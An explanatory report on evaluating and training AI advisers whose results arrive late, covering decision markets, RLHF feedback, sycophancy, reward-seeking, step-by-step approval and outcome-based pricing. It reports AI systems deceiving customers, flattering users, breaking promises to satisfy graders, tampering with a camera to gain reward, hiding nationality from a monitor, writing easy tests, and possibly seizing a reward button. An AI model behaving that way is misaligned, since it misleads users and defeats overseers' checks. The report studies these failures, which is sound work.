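To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues told their COVID-19 forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately, so they didn't have to guess what would lead the government to adopt it. The ordinary forecast used for comparison may still include some chance that the government will adopt the policy later. The firm should therefore ask what it would earn if it committed to Brazil tomorrow, and what it would earn if it couldn't enter for three years. If the entry were a year away instead of tomorrow, forecasters would have to guess what the market would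 be like by then.

### Decision markets and deliberate chance

A decision market uses people's bets to make the choice. The buyer opens a market on each option, picks the option with the best forecast and cancels all bets on the others. But this gives traders a reason to hide what they know.

Suppose the payments company is choosing between two designs. The market gives design A a 60% chance of meeting its cost target and design B a 52% chance. One trader knows that A's real chance is only 50%. If she moves the forecast for A to 50%, the company chooses B, cancels her bet on A, and pays her nothing. If she moves it only to 53%, the company still chooses A. Under the same logarithmic payment as in a self-resolving market, she can then expect to earn

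0.5 × ln(0.53/0.60) + 0.5 × ln(0.47/0.40) = 0.019

She profits by revealing only part of what she knows, and the company gets the worse design.

The company can fix this by leaving a little of the decision to chance. It builds the leading design with 90% probability and the other with 10%, then divides every payment by the probability it gave the design it built. If the trader is honest, A falls behind and has only a 10% chance of being built, but any payment on it is ten times as large. The two effects cancel out, so she can expect to earn 0.020. If she stops at 53%, she can expect only 0.019 after the same adjustment, which is slightly less than she would expect from being honest.

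Random selection also solves the mask-mandate problem, because the choice then depends only on the forecasts and the draw, and the adjusted payments account for both. But the company has to follow the draw. If managers overrule it whenever they privately doubt a design, traders will again have to guess what the choice reveals. Few boards would accept a 10% chance of taking the worse option in a decision that could ruin the firm.

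Leaving some choices to chance is much easier when there are many of them. The publisher whose agent picks 30 manuscripts a month could give three of those places to manuscripts drawn at random from the agent's rejects. After 18 months, the publisher would have 486 books that the agent chose and 54 that it rejected. If 60% of the chosen books and 40% of the rejected ones succeed, the publisher would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would have about 11 fewer successful books than if the agent had chosen them all, but it could use the sales figures for the rejected books to test its next model.

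The publisher could draw only from manuscripts that the agent rated almost as highly as its choices. It would then lose very few successful books, but would learn only whether the agent's finer distinctions are accurate.

### What to arrange before the decision

Most of these methods work much better if the buyer prepares for them on the day of delivery. The kitchen-equipment maker should choose its comparison firms before it enters Brazil, and record why it left others out. Abadie points out that researchers can calculate and publish synthetic control weights before a decision takes effect, because the weights depend only on earlier data. Publishing them early prevents anyone from trying different weights later until one set makes the decision look good. The firm should also agree how it will get the comparison firms' figures, perhaps through a trade association that collects them in confidence.

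The forecast of home profits in the firm's decision record can serve as a baseline. If the forecast assumes 3% annual growth in the home market but the market shrinks by 5%, the firm can adjust the baseline using a rule it wrote down in advance. The decision record should also include the explanations the firm would want to test if the venture failed and the records that would distinguish between them, because staff records and emails may be gone in three years.

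Finally, if two options seem equally good, the buyer should toss a coin. This doesn't lower the expected value, and managers' private hopes or worries then can't explain the choice. A single toss provides no comparison, but the buyer can often divide a decision into parts. Suppose an agent advises the firm to raise its prices, and the firm sells in 20 regions. It could pick one region at random, raise prices there first and build a synthetic control from the other 19. Because every region had the same chance of being picked, a p-value of 1 in 20 is now a real probability.

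Fifty firms that couldn't decide whether to expand abroad could also each toss a coin and pool their results, which would give them a small randomised trial. With 25 firms in each group and profits that vary by 20%, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 16% or more, but the firms would still learn far more than any of them could alone.

Some decisions can't be assessed by any of these methods. A company that dominates its market has no similar firms to compare itself with, and its decisions change what its competitors do. If a whole industry follows the same advice, no firm is left to show what would have happened without it. A single firm usually can't distinguish a 2% improvement in profit from ordinary variation, however carefully it prepares. The laboratory's choice of research programme is perhaps the hardest case, because no other laboratory's records can show what a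 discovery nobody has made would have been worth.

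## Training AI systems when outcomes arrive late

A company that trains an AI adviser, like its customers, has to judge advice before the results arrive. Training repeatedly scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. Waiting three years to see how each recommendation turned out would make this impractically slow. The developer needs a score soon after each output, and for advice that score is usually someone's opinion of the answer.

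The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The developer uses the raters' approval on delivery as an early indicator of the later benefit, and training searches very thoroughly for ways to raise that approval.

### When the answer sways the rater

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that approval fails predictably because a rater who scores advice as soon as she receives it has to forecast how it will turn out, and she bases that forecast partly on the advice itself. The model can therefore earn a higher score either by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic about the outcome.

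In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot has access to listings that show a $1,438 set has 8K but don't give a resolution for a $1,010 set. A chatbot trained on immediate approval tells the customer that the cheaper set has 8K, and the customer buys it.

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to have another model simulate what happens next and to show the rater the outcome before asking for a score. The rater then learns whether the television meets the requirement. The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot's claims about the television can't change the result. If the simulator wrongly treats 30% of sets with no listed resolution as having 8K, the scores will be somewhat inaccurate, but the chatbot can't raise that 30% with false claims.

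They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The customer had one firm requirement, and only the chatbot knew the features of the three options. Buying nothing had a benefit of 0, and buying something unsuitable had a benefit of −1. Otherwise, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,438 gave a benefit of 0.77.

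With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the true benefit fell. These are the final results for one shopping chatbot, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The customers would have done better buying nothing than following the first chatbot. The second chatbot still helped (0.12) when the simulator was the chatbot's own small model, which predicted outcomes less accurately.

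The chatbots were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model played the customers. Liang and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 200 people:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

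A shop that compared the two chatbots by same-day ratings would have found almost no difference. But the purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' answers were written in advance, and the study took about five minutes, so nobody experienced the consequences of a bad decision.

The method can also fail to penalize advice that omits a better option. In one case, a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended a $950 dishwasher without mentioning a suitable one for $770. The customer learned only that the $950 machine met the requirement, so the chatbot was not penalized for the omission. Liang and colleagues also tried giving raters full information about all the options, which narrowed the gap between satisfaction and benefit. A developer can provide that information for dishwashers, but nobody has full information about what the kitchen-equipment maker would have earned by staying at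 home.

The outcome was also easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K or doesn't. Simulated outcomes remove the reward for persuading the rater, but the adviser can still learn the simulator's mistakes. If a simulator overestimates success in foreign markets, training will reward an adviser for always recommending Brazil, even if the adviser never exaggerates.

### An update that users liked

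OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a similar problem reached the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Willison (2025) quotes its first explanation, that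 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. The company found the problem within days because anyone could see it by reading the answers, and more careful review before the release could have caught it. An update that made the model recommend foreign expansion slightly too often would have passed the same tests, and reviewers could not have found that problem by reading answers.

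OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns like those the testers raised, even when the ratings are good. This should help with faults that an expert can sense during testing.

### Models that aim for the grader's approval

Training on quick scores could also teach a model to care about the score itself. As long as the grader rewards helpful work, a model that tries to satisfy whoever grades it behaves the same as one that tries to help the user. To distinguish the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what models believe about the grader.

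The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, in a task where keeping the promise meant failing to finish.

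| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader "rewards finishing" | Broke promise when grader "rewards honesty" |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

What the model had learned about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' behaviour changed much less during training.

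This evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, without the safety training that a released model gets. The beliefs were also planted, and the training may have changed the models in other ways. But if the trend is general, it is a problem for anyone buying work whose results arrive late. A model that aims for the grader's approval has no particular reason to keep third-year maintenance costs low, because no grader will see them, and its work may look just as good on delivery as that of a model that does.

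### Asking people weeks later

The simplest alternative is to ask people later whether the advice helped. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI providers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They suggest contacting willing users days or weeks after a conversation to ask about regret and progress towards their goals. For larger studies, they recommend established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

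In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) propose watching four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI brought early productivity gains but gradually eroded the doctors' expertise, a loss that a survey after each conversation would have missed.

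Follow-ups measure something much closer to what people want from advice, and they work for questions that no simulator can answer. But the signal is weak. If a change in how a model gives advice improved well-being by 0.02 standard deviations, detecting the improvement would take 39,200 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups. Training requires judging a huge number of such changes. Denton and colleagues add that diary and panel studies are hard to run on a large scale, and that late results are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because so much else happens in people's lives.

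The reports can also mislead. In the British trial of personal advice, people who acted on a suggestion felt better afterwards even when the suggestion was about their hobbies. A model trained on such reports might learn to recommend whatever people are most likely to do.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- Signs within a single reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these signs predict later outcomes.
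- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, which gives the developer a score at every step.
- Comparisons of whole conversations by their results, such as which left the user with less regret.

The first two are early indicators, and can fail in the same ways as any other early indicator once a model is trained to raise them. The third needs late results for every conversation it compares. Anderson and colleagues would first use follow-ups only to test models, then train on the follow-ups once researchers have validated them. That seems sensible, since a measure that nobody trains on is much harder to game.

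They also take seriously the objection that a company shouldn't decide what is good for people. Under their proposal, users would choose between an assistant that carries out orders and a coach that challenges them, and could always overrule either one. The problem is easier for business buyers, who can usually name the result they want. Both papers argue for a change of direction, but neither reports training a model this way.

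### Training on forecasts that have resolved

Developers can train a model on real outcomes by having it make forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model by scoring its predictions about real events once they resolve, and reports better accuracy and calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen). The model can't raise its score through flattery, because the score depends on what happened.

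*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using the Brier score as the reward. The model's calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and its web searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. It finished very slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model from 2025. Its advantage was largest on questions where the market had no clear favorite.

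To avoid long waits, developers tend to choose questions that resolve quickly. Every evening, *FutureWorld* (2026) collects questions that should resolve the next day. The following evening it looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. If it can't find an answer by then, it discards the question, so a forecast of the kitchen-equipment maker's third-year sales would never get into the training data.

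A developer can avoid the wait by training a model on old cases, but the model may already know how they turned out. For example, a developer could ask a model in 2026 to forecast how market entries from 2020 would turn out by 2023, and score the forecast immediately. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that such cases let the developer calculate a reward at every step of training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that the model doesn't need to have read the answer itself. Anything in its training data written after the forecast's starting date, here 2020, can give the answer away, such as a 2022 article on the growth of Brazilian retailers.

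*TEMPO* tackles a related leak, in which a model relies on evidence from after the cutoff date. It samples several answers to each question and gives priority to removing leaks over improving accuracy. If each answer has probability q of containing a leak, the chance that all G answers are clean is

(1 − q)^G

If each answer has a 10% chance of leaking later evidence, the chance that none of eight answers leaks is only 43%, so even occasional leaks hold back the part of training that rewards accuracy. This training teaches a model not to cite later evidence, but a developer can't easily make it forget what it knows. For a clean three-year forecast, all three years must come after the model's training data ends, so the developer has to wait three years or use an older, weaker model.

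Training on forecasts should improve the parts of advice that depend on predicting events, such as regulators' decisions, but it can't show which option would have been better.

### Rewarding the long-run result

A developer could instead reward an agent directly for what the buyer wants, such as three-year profit. Raters wouldn't need to see why a decision was good, so the agent could learn strategies that people wouldn't think of.

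Late outcomes slow training. Suppose training takes 500 rounds, and each round needs fresh decisions from the latest version of the model. Training would take about 16 months if results arrived the next day, but 1,500 years if they took three years to arrive. Running more ventures at once wouldn't shorten the rounds. The developer could train on stored results, but those would cover only the choices earlier models made.

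Developers can also learn very little from one profit figure about which of an agent's thousands of steps helped. Anderson and colleagues warn that as results become rarer and noisier, training drifts towards whatever the developer can measure often. Denton and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent in social media, where platforms moved from rewarding clicks to rewarding "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which addicted users also do.

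More seriously, the agent may learn to influence the measurement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simple simulated world. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. When trained for its total reward over many steps, the agent pushed one box in front of the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole and scored twice.

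An agent with three years to work has many more opportunities to influence how its results are judged. If the reward depends on a customer saying after six weeks that he doesn't regret his decision, an agent that talks to him every day can spend those weeks assuring him that he was right. Simulated outcomes avoid this because the agent never communicates with the simulator.

### Approving one step at a time

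Farquhar and colleagues propose giving up late results altogether. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. Under their method, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, and the agent gets no credit for what happens later:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval of the step

Suppose that before running the Brazilian venture, an agent chooses how the firm will measure sales. It can count payments received, or goods shipped to the distributor whether or not anyone pays for them.

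| Measure of sales | Overseer's approval | Score a year later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Goods shipped | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours counting shipments because the total is higher. Under Farquhar and colleagues' method, only the overseer's approval affects the first choice, so the agent learns to count payments. The overseer doesn't have to realise that counting shipments is a trick, as long as they approve of it slightly less than counting payments.

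The method worked in their experiments with language models. In one, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. With step-by-step approval, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

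In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests. Training with step-by-step approval led to lower scores in training but better programs, as measured by tests the model never saw.

In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on how well a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone, because the copy responded to it. The researchers use this result to argue against feedback based on outcomes, including Liang and colleagues' simulated outcomes, for future systems much more capable than people.

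But they acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from swaying the overseer with a single persuasive answer, which is what went wrong with the shopping chatbots. To prevent this, they would rely on better ways of checking each step. Simulated outcomes therefore seem more useful for one-off advice where a simulator can be reasonably accurate. Step-by-step approval suits an agent that works for months and could influence how others measure its success.

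Its main drawback is that the agent learns only what the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a blunder until the game was over, and an agent trained this way would probably never have learned it. A laboratory might lose its most original research directions for the same reason. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for existing systems, because people could still find and fix most such tricks.

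The overseer's judgment needn't be quick or come from one person. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a prediction market or a research team could supply it, as long as nobody uses the actual result. Peer-prediction scores would also meet that condition. But a market could reward the trick in the loan example, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score.

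A developer can still learn from late results without using them to reward the agent. It could record which overseers approved which steps, wait for the results, and then give more weight to overseers whose judgments proved accurate. Over time, this may favour overseers who approve of tricks that raise the measured result, so the developer should have someone investigate the biggest successes as well as the failures.

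## Relying on AI work before its results are known

Most buyers must rely on AI work before they know how it turned out, because the results come too late to wait for. They have to decide how much to rely on it and how to limit the damage if it turns out badly.

### How a poor system could spread

Many buyers could come to depend on a system that doesn't serve them. The argument has five steps:

1. Buyers adopt AI systems because of what they can see at delivery.
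2. Some harms appear years later, or are spread so thinly that no single buyer notices them.
3. In the meantime, buyers commit themselves further to the systems.
4. Some of these commitments are very costly or impossible to undo.
5. A capable system that doesn't serve its buyers could therefore be in wide use before anyone knows.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, gave an early version of this argument for society as a whole in *What failure looks like* (2019). An AI can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches and seeing which ones work, but trial and error isn't enough to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. People would correct bad measures for a while, but eventually the system would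 become too complicated for them to fix. Many would be getting richer, so well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse such changes. By then AI systems would be doing most of the work, and "almost all of the people doing anything in the world", among whom he counted the AI systems, would oppose going back. He was describing what could happen if efforts to align AI failed. In 2019 he thought it more likely that those efforts would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

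### Which steps have evidence

The first step is well supported. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, for example, reached the public because early users liked it.

There is also good evidence that people can miss thinly spread harms. In the Kenyan trial, the weaker businesses' losses became visible only when researchers compared hundreds of owners. There is less evidence of harms that take years to appear. The added complexity in Cursor projects and the cancer specialists' loss of expertise both suggest that such harms occur, but nobody knows how common or serious they are.

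Buyers are delegating more, though some of the growth may be a response to results they have already checked. When delegation grows fast, known results cover only a small part of the work. Suppose the number of decisions that buyers delegate to AI doubles every six months, and each decision takes three years to show its results. Use grows 64-fold in that time, so buyers know the results of only about 1.6% of all the decisions they have delegated.

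The fourth step is plausible for individual buyers. The payments company can't cheaply replace its architecture, and a firm that dismisses its market analysts may be unable to hire them back. Christiano's claim that a whole society could lose the ability to turn back is conjecture.

The conclusion is also unproven. The first four steps could all be true of a system that serves its buyers well. Training on quick approval could produce a system that doesn't, but nobody has shown that a widely used system is doing slow, hidden harm on a large scale. If the argument is right, such harm would be hard to find, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring and the argument is difficult to test.

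### Can buyers wait and see?

The best reply is that people usually find out when an AI system has done its job badly. One reader of Christiano's post imagined AI traffic lights that reduce jams by sending drivers in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. Drivers would complain, and engineers would fix the lights. After a few such failures, cities would test new systems for longer before using them.

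An AI safety researcher made a more general version of this reply in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), arguing that people can judge most work by waiting for its results. A company with a bad head of marketing eventually notices that it has no new customers, and one with a bad technical chief eventually notices that its website doesn't work. A bridge is an exception, because its failure may be both far in the future and catastrophic.

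Carlsmith had anticipated part of this, arguing that results such as profits are too slow and too few to train on easily. The researcher answered that people reached the moon without practising on thousands of earlier landings, and that an AI that can make long-term plans and wants a reward at the end might not need to practise either.

*Reward button alignment*, a post by the same researcher, describes how this could work. The owner trains an AI to want someone to press a button, much as a person might crave an addictive drug. The owner then gives it an account with $100,000 and promises to press the button if the account yields $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the owner waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for wrongdoing and the public has time to complain. The owner doesn't need any skill at judging the AI's decisions.

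Waiting works unusually well in this example, because $100,000 doesn't turn into $1 billion by itself. Suppose the owner instead hands over a business worth $100 million and promises to press the button if the AI makes it worth 5% more than it would otherwise have been. A year of checking the accounts wouldn't show whether it had. Similarly, a firm will notice if its head of marketing drives away every customer, but probably won't notice if sales are 5% lower than they would have been under a better head of marketing.

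The post calls the button a "terrible plan" for a different reason. The button works only until the AI can seize it or manipulate its owner. Until then, it could make companies enormous amounts of money without anyone learning to judge AI work properly. That weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope, that companies will have to solve evaluation to profit from AI. If they can make most of the money by waiting, they have less reason to solve it for the remaining cases.

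Alignment research may be one of those cases. An AI that wants its owner to press the reward button will look for a plan that convinces the owner, and experts have disagreed for years about which plans would work. The owner also can't withhold the reward after the AI has taken control.

One commenter finds this too pessimistic and argues that alignment is more like building bridges, because people can fail many times and learn from each failure. That is true as long as the failures are small enough to survive and people recognise them in time. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the first AI systems people trust to manage AI risks would only have to be good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. It suggests that if they started out good enough, there might be a better than 90% chance that they would cope even if they had only about a month's lead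 over other dangers. But the figure is a rough guess, and people would have to decide whether the first systems were good enough before seeing how they turned out.

### Reputation, liability and competition

Suppliers' own interests also give ordinary buyers some protection. A supplier that hopes to sell to the same firms for decades has a reason to care about results in three years, even if no buyer can check them now. Its reputation belongs to the company rather than to one model, so replacing the model doesn't erase it. But a bad result harms that reputation only if buyers can trace the result to the supplier. They could trace it if a payments system lost customers' money, but probably not if market advice cost them 5% of their profits.

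Legal liability has a similar limit. The threat of paying damages later gives a supplier a reason to be careful now, but to recover them, the kitchen-equipment maker would have to show what it would have earned without the advice. The contract may also cap damages. If the cap is a year's fees of $100,000 and the advice loses the maker $5 million, the supplier would pay at most 2% of the loss.

Competing suppliers have reason to look for faults in each other's work, and a buyer should let them. They help most with faults they can demonstrate at once, such as a made-up competitor in a market report, and less with results that haven't happened yet. Competition also didn't stop advertisers from misjudging returns they couldn't measure.

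Competition between buyers can make the problem worse. Redwood Research expects that avoiding reliance on AI will become "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" as the systems improve. A firm that waits for three years of evidence may lose its market to one that didn't wait, even if that firm was just lucky.

### Committing in stages

A buyer can often get some evidence without waiting for all of it. Suppose the Brazilian venture needs $10 million, and the kitchen-equipment maker thinks it has a 60% chance of working. If it works, the firm gains $6 million after recovering its investment. If it fails, the firm loses $8 million. Committing everything now is worth

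0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = $0.4 million

Alternatively, the firm could spend $1 million of the budget on a pilot in one city and decide after a year whether to spend the other $9 million. If the venture works, the delay reduces the gain by $1 million, to $5 million. If the firm stops after the pilot, it loses the $1 million it spent.

The pilot's value depends on how much the firm learns from it. Suppose a venture that would work has an 80% chance of a good pilot, and one that would fail has a 30% chance. The firm continues only if the pilot goes well. The table compares this pilot with one that always shows correctly whether the venture would work, and with one that reveals nothing, after which the firm continues anyway.

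| Choice | Average result if the venture would work | Average result if it would fail | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit $10 million now | +$6 million | −$8 million | +$0.4 million |
| Pilot that is always right | +$5 million | −$1 million | +$2.6 million |
| Pilot that is sometimes wrong | +$3.8 million | −$3.1 million | +$1.04 million |
| Pilot that reveals nothing | +$5 million | −$8 million | −$0.2 million |

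Even the imperfect pilot is worth $640,000 more than committing at once, and it would remain the better choice until delay cost about $2.3 million. But the firm shouldn't run a pilot just because it seems prudent. If competitors will take two years to respond, a one-year pilot won't reveal how, and the firm may pay for the delay and learn very little.

The choice also depends on how confident the firm is at the start. With the imperfect pilot, committing at once is better if the chance of success is above about 69%. The firm should get its estimate of that chance from someone other than the agent that recommended Brazil. If that agent exaggerated and said 75% instead of 60%, the firm would skip the test that might have exposed the exaggeration.

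### Keeping a way back

Some decisions can't be divided, but the buyer can pay to make them reversible. This helps only if the buyer discovers a failure while there is still time to reverse the decision. Suppose the payments company can keep its old database running for a year after the migration, at a cost of $400,000. The migration has a 20% chance of failing, and a failure would cost $3 million to repair if the company couldn't switch back. If every failure would show up within the year, keeping the old database would save an average of $600,000, which is more than it costs. If only half would, it would save an average of $300,000, and the company shouldn't pay for it.

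A buyer that delegates many decisions can also limit how many are waiting for results. The limit follows from how much it can afford to lose:

maximum number waiting = affordable extra loss / expected extra loss per decision if the agent is poor

The publisher's agent chooses 30 manuscripts a month, and sales figures take 18 months to arrive, so 540 books are waiting before the first results come in. Suppose a poor agent's choices fail 20 percentage points more often than a good agent's, and each failure costs $50,000. The expected extra loss is $10,000 per book, or $5.4 million for all 540. If the publisher can afford to lose only $1.8 million, it should have no more than 180 books waiting, which lets the agent choose ten a month. The publisher can raise the limit as good results come in.

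Human editors could choose the other 20. The publisher could then compare the agent's choices with theirs, particularly if it assigned manuscripts to the agent and the editors at random. The editors would also stay in practice in case the publisher had to stop using the agent. Editors who only approve the agent's choices may lose the ability to choose well themselves. Carlsmith worries that delegation can weaken people's understanding and control even when AI systems behave broadly as intended, though he thinks the benefits for safety research are probably worth that risk.

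A second AI supplier is cheaper than a team of editors and protects the publisher if the first supplier raises its prices or withdraws a model. It offers less protection against bad judgment, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### Paying for results

Buyers can also make part of the supplier's pay depend on results. Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI pricing and monetization playbook* distinguishes between charging for use, for completed tasks and for successful outcomes. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* that 23% of surveyed companies building AI products charged for successful outcomes, up from 18% six months earlier.

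Under the best-known contracts, customers pay for results that come quickly. The software company Intercom charges $0.99 each time its agent, Fin, resolves a customer's enquiry. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI has offered some major customers similar terms for tasks such as support requests. A supplier can usually tell within minutes or days whether it has earned its fee, whereas the kitchen-equipment maker would have to wait years.

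These contracts protect buyers from paying for work that plainly fails. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each resolution to cost it $1.21 at first, so Intercom, rather than its customers, stood to lose 22 cents every time Fin succeeded. But waiving the fee doesn't compensate the buyer for the harm a bad answer causes.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as a result. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, notes that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge by result but define "result" differently. If a contract counts an enquiry as resolved when the customer stops replying, the supplier earns the same fee whether the customer got an answer or gave up.

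Paying for quick results could also draw attention away from slower ones. Suppose a customer's invoice is wrong every month because of one faulty setting. At $0.99 per resolution, an agent that corrects each invoice earns its supplier $11.88 a year, while one that fixes the setting earns $0.99. Over the year, the monthly reports would show twelve successes for the first agent and one for the second. It is unclear whether current contracts have had this effect, but a buyer can guard against it by also tracking how often customers come back with the same problem and how many leave within a year.

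For slower work, the buyer can hold back part of the fee until the late result arrives. Suppose careful design raises the chance that the payments system will meet its third-year cost target from 50% to 70%, and costs the supplier an extra $10,000. If the payments company holds back $30,000, being careful raises the supplier's expected pay by only $6,000, which isn't enough. It would have to hold back more than $50,000:

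amount held back > cost of extra care / increase in the chance of success

The supplier will probably charge more for waiting three years and for the risk of missing the target through bad luck. A larger payment also gives the supplier more reason to manipulate the result. If it also maintains the system, it could postpone expensive repairs until the fourth year and collect the full fee. The company should therefore have someone else decide which repairs are due, and include any overdue repairs in the third-year cost.
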